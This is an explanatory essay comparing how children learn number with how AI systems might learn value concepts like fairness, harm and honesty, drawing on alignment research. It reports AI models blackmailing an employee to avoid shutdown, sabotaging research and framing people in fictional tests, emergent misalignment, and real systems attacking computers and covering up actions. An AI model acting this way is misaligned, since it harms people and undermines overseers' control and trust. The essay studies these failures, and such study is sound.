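It is hard to tell whether language models would have found the integers without people, because they learn from what people write. This matters much less for human values. A developer who wants an AI system to treat people fairly can teach it fairness from human writing and feedback, so the system doesn't need to discover the concept unaided. The harder problem is finding out whether the system has learned the concept people have, or only something that agrees with it on the training examples.

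### Concepts before values

The AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala argued that an AI system has to understand human values to respect them, and that it needs concepts similar to ours to understand them, according to a project summary in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that researchers should align concepts before trying to align values.

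In one of their examples, a young child watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. She thinks the tall glass holds more because she doesn't yet have the concept of volume. Even if she and an adult both want equal shares, she will object to an equal division and may accept one that gives her less juice in a taller glass. An adult who saw only her objection might think she was greedy, when she cares about fairness but is wrong about volume.

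Networks can make similar mistakes. Rane and colleagues mention a network that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. If ordered to protect wolves, a system with that concept might guard snow instead.

The argument is convincing for mismatches as large as these, but it doesn't show that concepts must match exactly. Rane and colleagues accept that two people can talk about apples even if one pictures a sweet red apple and the other a tart green one. How close the match has to be depends on the cases the system will face.

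Concepts don't have to be learned before the rules that use them, either. *Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015) discusses an AI system told to stay inside a lead box. "Inside this box" is hard to define rigorously, so people might tell the system which of its actions count as leaving. Sotala suggests that this feedback would reflect how people understand the world, and that the system could learn that understanding from it. The system would then learn the concept and the rule from the same feedback, much as Emma can learn what "two" means from requests for two crackers.

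### Do babies prefer helpers?

Children start learning number words with two systems already in place, the approximate number system and parallel individuation. The best-known candidate for a moral counterpart is a preference for characters who help others.

In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a puppet, the Climber, that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. Sometimes a Helper bumped it up the hill, and sometimes a Hinderer bumped it down. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) reports that six- and ten-month-olds then reached for the Helper more often than for the Hinderer. Infants also chose the Helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the Hinderer.

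*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed a simpler explanation, that infants liked whichever character they associated with the Climber's bouncing. Hamlin responded with experiments that tested bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that the preference depended on whether the Climber looked towards its goal.

Other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the Helper.

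A much larger study, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The Helper was preferred by 49.34 per cent. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent preferred the one that pushed it up. If about half of the infants were in each condition, chance could shift either figure by about six percentage points, so a strong preference for helpers in this experiment is unlikely.

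The result doesn't rule out a preference under other conditions, because ManyBabies, the collaboration behind the study, used video instead of a live puppet show. Hamlin took part in the project, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the result. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports a positive result, but it used a scene with a ball and measured where infants looked, not what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, though an infant could look longer at a character without liking it.

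The evidence for an inborn moral sense is therefore much weaker than the evidence for an inborn sense of quantity. This difference may matter less for AI than it seems, because language models develop precise codes for number despite starting with no sense of quantity.

Inborn dispositions could still help children choose the right meaning from the many that fit their experience. Sotala quotes Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who worry that children learn what sharing means partly because people are born inclined to return favours. An AI system without that inclination might draw a different lesson from the same examples.

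### No next word after "fair"

Carey's theory of bootstrapping depends on the count list, in which the number words come in a fixed order. Words like "fair", "harmful" and "honest" have no fixed order, so they don't give a child anything like that list.

Rane and colleagues still find Carey's theory useful for AI. They compare it with image generators that connect pictures to representations of words already learned from text. The comparison includes Carey's placeholders but leaves out the step that gives number words exact meanings. Barner's theory may be a better model for learning values, since it says that children learn from years of practice and grasp the general rule late.

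The integers also have only one correct continuation. Someone who understands the successor function can say what follows 4,999 without ever having counted that far. Most concepts can be extended in more than one way. In episode *18* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong discusses concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which a system learned it. An AI system might have to decide what "mass" means after learning about special relativity, or whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog.

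Extending fairness is harder because people disagree about the answer. Suppose two children tidy a room and get 12 crackers between them. Two simple rules for dividing the crackers are

equal share = crackers ÷ number of children

share by work = crackers × (time this child worked ÷ total time worked)

Suppose two children can divide twelve crackers equally or in proportion to how long each worked. If each works for 30 minutes, both rules give them six crackers each. If one works for 40 minutes and the other for 20, the equal rule still gives six each, but the proportional rule gives eight and four. A learner that has seen only children who worked equally long can't tell which rule its teachers follow.

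The looping number system that Rips and colleagues described poses a similar problem, but simplicity and a sense of amount both count against it. Neither helps us choose between the two rules in the crackers case, because both are short and both have sensible defenders. More examples would show which rule people use, but different people may use different rules, or the same person may use one at home and another at work.

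Arithmetic is also easy to check. A program can mark a million sums in a moment, but people have to judge whether each division of goods is fair, and they will disagree about some cases.

Some values are easier to check than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents propose training methods, try each one for about 30 minutes and use the scores to improve it.

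The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Progress can therefore be fast when results are easy to check. But the benchmarks measure behavior, so a model that deceives people less often may have learned better habits without a better concept of honesty.

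### Are values natural abstractions?

If human values were natural abstractions, any capable learner would tend to find them, so the ambiguity of the examples would matter less. This view has some support, since people can usually tell what someone means by "unfair" from a few examples and without a definition, as they can with "tree". Harm is hard to define without leaving loopholes, but so are ordinary concepts like "tree". Values shape how people behave, so a learner that gets good at predicting people should come to represent their values. Any species that lives in large groups of unrelated individuals may also need some idea of cheating and fair exchange.

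The case against starts from the same facts about evolution. Natural selection gave people a collection of separate inclinations that helped their ancestors reproduce, and there may be no short summary of them. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might have little use for fairness between individuals. Human cultures also differ in their values, even though people's minds are far more like one another than like a neural network. Wentworth himself is more confident that the natural abstraction hypothesis covers the things people care about than that it covers their values.

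The case for natural abstraction seems stronger for harm than for fairness. A learner would find it hard to predict what animals do without representing injury and pain, but it could do so without working out how to divide crackers fairly between two children.

However, a language model can learn a concept that isn't natural. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn in chess, which nobody would invent without the game. Models learn about pawns from human writing, and they can learn about fairness in the same way. Whether fairness is a natural abstraction matters more when a system meets situations that the writing doesn't cover. Experience might not correct a mistaken idea of fairness the way it would tend to correct a mistaken idea of a tree.

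A system's idea of the world can also change after it has learned a value. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes a system with a reliable safety property that depends on its concept of a human being. If the system later adopts a theory of the world that doesn't include human beings, the property may fail. According to the essay, this kind of change is likely in theoretical concepts, such as those of physics, but not in everyday ones such as dogs and tables. Values probably involve both kinds of concept, since "pain" is close to an everyday concept and "rights" depends on a lot of theory.

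Training on human approval also risks teaching a model to predict what people say about values instead of teaching it the values. For sums, what people say seldom differs from the correct answer, because people can agree on it. In moral cases, what people say can differ from their values when they are misinformed or praise a principle they don't follow.

Current models may already have a fairly good idea of what people value. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most of them pretty well aligned, and would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus, an older model, would reach after more knowledge and thought over those that a typical person would reach in the same way. But evhub is still very worried about future systems. Both attitudes are reasonable if the models' concepts are only convergent, since those concepts could then agree with people's in ordinary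 cases and differ in cases that a powerful system seeks out.

### Knowing what is harmful and avoiding it

Emma may one day know exactly what "five" means and still hand over three crackers when her father asks for five, because she wants to keep the rest. That wouldn't mean she can't count. A system can likewise have an accurate concept of harm and still do harmful things.

In a comment on *Concept Safety*, Sotala treats understanding and caring as separate problems. An AI system that knows what people want but isn't motivated to do it has learned the concept without adopting the value. Sotala hopes to build the system's goals out of concepts it shares with people, but describes this as only part of a solution.

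*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a model applying the right concept to a new case and then acting against it. In a fictional test, a model working for a company reads emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that threatened the employee often wrote out their reasons first. One wrote that using the information "could be considered blackmail", but that its assigned goal was more important.

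The blackmail case differs from the failures of models that miscounted a list until researchers had them write out the items first. Those models had a working procedure but didn't apply it. The model that resorted to blackmail had already identified the problem, so a reminder might not have helped. Because written reasoning isn't a complete record of what a model computes, as Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 showed, this example can't establish why the model acted as it did. It does show that a model can correctly describe an action as wrong and still take it.

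A better concept of human values could make some failures harder to notice. A model that accurately predicts what people want to see can imitate it more convincingly when its own goals are different. Researchers therefore have to test a model's understanding of values separately from its conduct.

### Training that carries over

Number studies distinguish a network that fills gaps between its examples from one that has learned a rule for new cases. Kutasov and colleagues made a similar comparison for behavior. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three kinds of fictional dilemma, where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

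| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22 |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15 |
| An AI resists them and reasons about its values | 30 million | About 3 |
| More examples with reasoning | 85 million | About 1 |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1 or less |

The second row is surprising because all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI system behaving well in a situation very similar to the test. Examples that included reasons worked much better. To get them, the researchers gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about things like honesty and openness, then removed those instructions before training.

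In the advice data, a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, whereas in the test the AI itself has to act. Training on this data still worked about as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with roughly one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better in a broader automated assessment of its conduct. This is like a child learning about adding one from apples and then applying it to buttons.

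The subject of the advice can't explain the whole effect, because the quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. A model had revised each answer to bring it closer to Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, they should, among other things, be honest, act on good values and avoid harm. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this revision, the model trained on the advice misbehaved 19 per cent of the time. The researchers think the benefit comes from the reasons in the revised answers, but the revision may have improved the answers in other ways too.

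Direct practice can also make a test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well, neither of which described the test situations. With the best mixture, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents lasted through later training that rewarded harmless conduct. Anthropic also reports, in a summary of related work, that teaching models the content of such a document improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

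A model might still recite the constitution without adopting it, just as Chang and Bisk's transformers could reproduce the list of numbers to 100 but couldn't count past 50. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also answered open questions better and blackmailed less often. They take this as a sign that the models had partly internalised the content. The evidence is suggestive, but the models differed in how much they had read, and more reading could have improved recall and conduct separately.

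In one contrary result, models given this training described their own beliefs differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. These models had learned Claude's intended values more fully than they had adopted them as their own.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is less encouraging overall. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over to situations unlike those in training, while the results of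 their weakest method show how easily it can fail to do so.

### When narrow training spreads

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct can start to behave badly in general. Researchers have described such cases since 2025 and call them emergent misalignment. In one version, the training examples contain only risky financial advice. In another, from OpenAI, they contain inaccurate health information.

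It is odd that a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's conduct broadly when 10,000 good examples barely changed it in a nearly identical test. A model may represent several kinds of character, with training changing which one it plays. Training on bad advice of any sort would then make a generally bad character more likely. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that in a fictional test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

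OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model trained on health information. The researchers compared answers that showed the unwanted behaviour with answers that didn't, and estimated how much each of many internal components contributed to the difference. They then strengthened or weakened the components that contributed most and graded the new answers, to test whether those components affect the model's behaviour.

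Emergent misalignment suggests that models connect different kinds of wrongdoing, since otherwise training on dangerous health advice would affect only health advice. But they may be connected by the idea of a character who does harm, rather than by a concept of harm. Researchers could test this by asking the altered model to judge other people's advice. If it still identified dangerous advice accurately while giving such advice itself, the training would have changed its behaviour but not its concept of harm.

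Probes need particular care in such models. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a constant trace in a model's hidden states, even when the model is processing unrelated web pages. A probe that seems to detect bad intentions might therefore detect only the fine-tuning.

### A representation of harm that changes answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported one of the more direct interventions on how a model responds to harm in *Circuits Updates*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the person asking would use the answer to hurt someone, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent.

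They traced the effect to the model's attention heads. Components that detect harm interacted with a component associated with refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing only the refusal component brought accuracy back to 93 per cent.

The model must still have had most of the information it needed, since it could answer correctly once the researchers removed the obstacle. Its representation of harm also affected the answers. However, its accuracy of 48.1 per cent is about what guessing would give, while a model that deliberately chose the wrong answer every time would have scored zero. The tested model may have lost access to the answer on many questions, or misled the person on some and helped on others.

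The experiment doesn't establish how general the representation is, because a sentence about hurting someone contains obvious clues. The researchers describe this work as preliminary. A more informative test would use harmful plans that sound innocent and innocent plans that contain violent words, such as killing a frozen computer program.

The case also shows why the concept of harm has no single correct extension to new cases. The model may prevent an injury by giving a false answer, but a person who values both honesty and safety might prefer an open refusal. The constitution calls for honesty and avoiding harm, and people can disagree about how to combine them in cases it doesn't describe.

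### Tests to borrow from the number studies

Zeng and colleagues removed zero from the training problems, so they could show that their networks didn't work it out. Researchers could similarly remove one kind of harm, such as failing to warn someone of a danger, and see whether a model trained on other kinds recognises it. Filtering the text would be very hard, since stories and news reports are full of people who fail to warn each other.

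An invented value would be easier to control than a real one. Researchers could write stories about an imaginary town whose people have their own rule for sharing, without ever stating the rule. They could then ask a model trained on these stories about divisions that none of the stories contain. The researchers would know the correct answer, as they do with sums. The best test cases would be those where plausible rules give different answers, such as dividing something between two people who worked for different lengths of time.

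Real values need a different standard where people disagree. Suppose 70 per cent of people would divide the 12 crackers equally and 30 per cent would divide them by work. Researchers could ask a model to predict a randomly chosen person's answer and score it by surprisal. A model that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average surprisal of 0.61. One that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 does worse, with an average of 0.93, because it is overconfident. This would test how well a model predicts people's use of the concept of fairness, but not whether it acts fairly.

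A value concept should also work in different formats. A system that recognises theft in a written story should recognise it in a video, and in a computer command that moves money. Juan and colleagues tested this for number by using directions found with text to change a model's answers about pictures. Researchers could apply the same measure of recovery to harm, with random directions scoring 0 per cent and a format's own directions 100 per cent. If interventions on computer commands changed the model's judgement as predicted 80 per cent of the time with directions from commands, 50 per cent with directions from conversations, and 5 per cent with random directions, recovery would be 60 per cent. The model would then represent harm in partly the same way in both formats. Low recovery would suggest that safety training in conversations might not carry over to actions. Kutasov and colleagues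 found that almost all of Claude 4's harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools, and that adding descriptions of tools, even ones the model never needed, improved its conduct in the dilemmas.

Similar comparisons between people and models may be possible. Sotala describes a study in which people in a brain scanner saw either the names or drawings of tools and dwellings. The researchers trained a program on brain responses to the words from all but one person, then tested it on the remaining person's responses to the drawings. It reliably told tools from dwellings for 8 of the 12 people. Sotala suggests looking for a translation between human brain activity and an AI system's internal representations. Tools and dwellings look quite different, though, and nobody knows whether this would work for something like fairness.

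Interventions could also distinguish having a concept from acting on it. Researchers could write two stories that differ only in whether Ben has agreed to let Ana take his bicycle, then copy the part of the hidden state that seems to represent consent from one story to the other. They could then check whether the model's verdict on Ana changes, and whether its own behavior changes when it controls the bicycle's lock.

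| Effect of the change | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Verdict and action both change | One representation affects judgement and conduct |
| Only the verdict changes | The model has the concept but doesn't act on it here |
| Only the action changes | A separate habit governs conduct |
| Neither changes | The edit missed the representation, or the model doesn't use it |

The number studies give reasons to be careful with this test. Geiger and colleagues found directions that worked perfectly for the relation between two words but encoded only the words' identities. The directions found with the bicycle cases should therefore also be tested on cases that share no vocabulary with them, such as reading someone's diary. A failed edit would be weak evidence, as it was when Dalton tried to erase the carry from a sum.

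Stability under optimisation is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Optimisation here means searching for whatever scores best by some measure. Researchers could ask one model to rate plans for harmlessness and have another repeatedly rewrite the plans to raise the rating. People would judge samples from each round without seeing the scores. If the model's ratings kept rising while people's judgements got worse, the search would have found a difference between the model's concept of harmlessness and people's. The search has to be thorough, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan's image network looked robust until other researchers attacked it with a stronger method.

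Further training is a search too, because it changes the model in whatever way earns more reward. The benefits Kutasov and colleagues saw lasted through later training, but that training rewarded harmless conduct, so it pushed in the same direction. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating earns more reward. A stricter experiment would reward a model for something that sometimes conflicts with honesty, such as making sales, and regularly repeat the tests of the model's concept of honesty and its conduct. If the model began to deceive customers but could still identify deception in others, its motivation would have changed. If it also stopped counting its own sales talk as deception, its concept would have changed as well, and asking it whether it was being honest would no longer reveal the problem.
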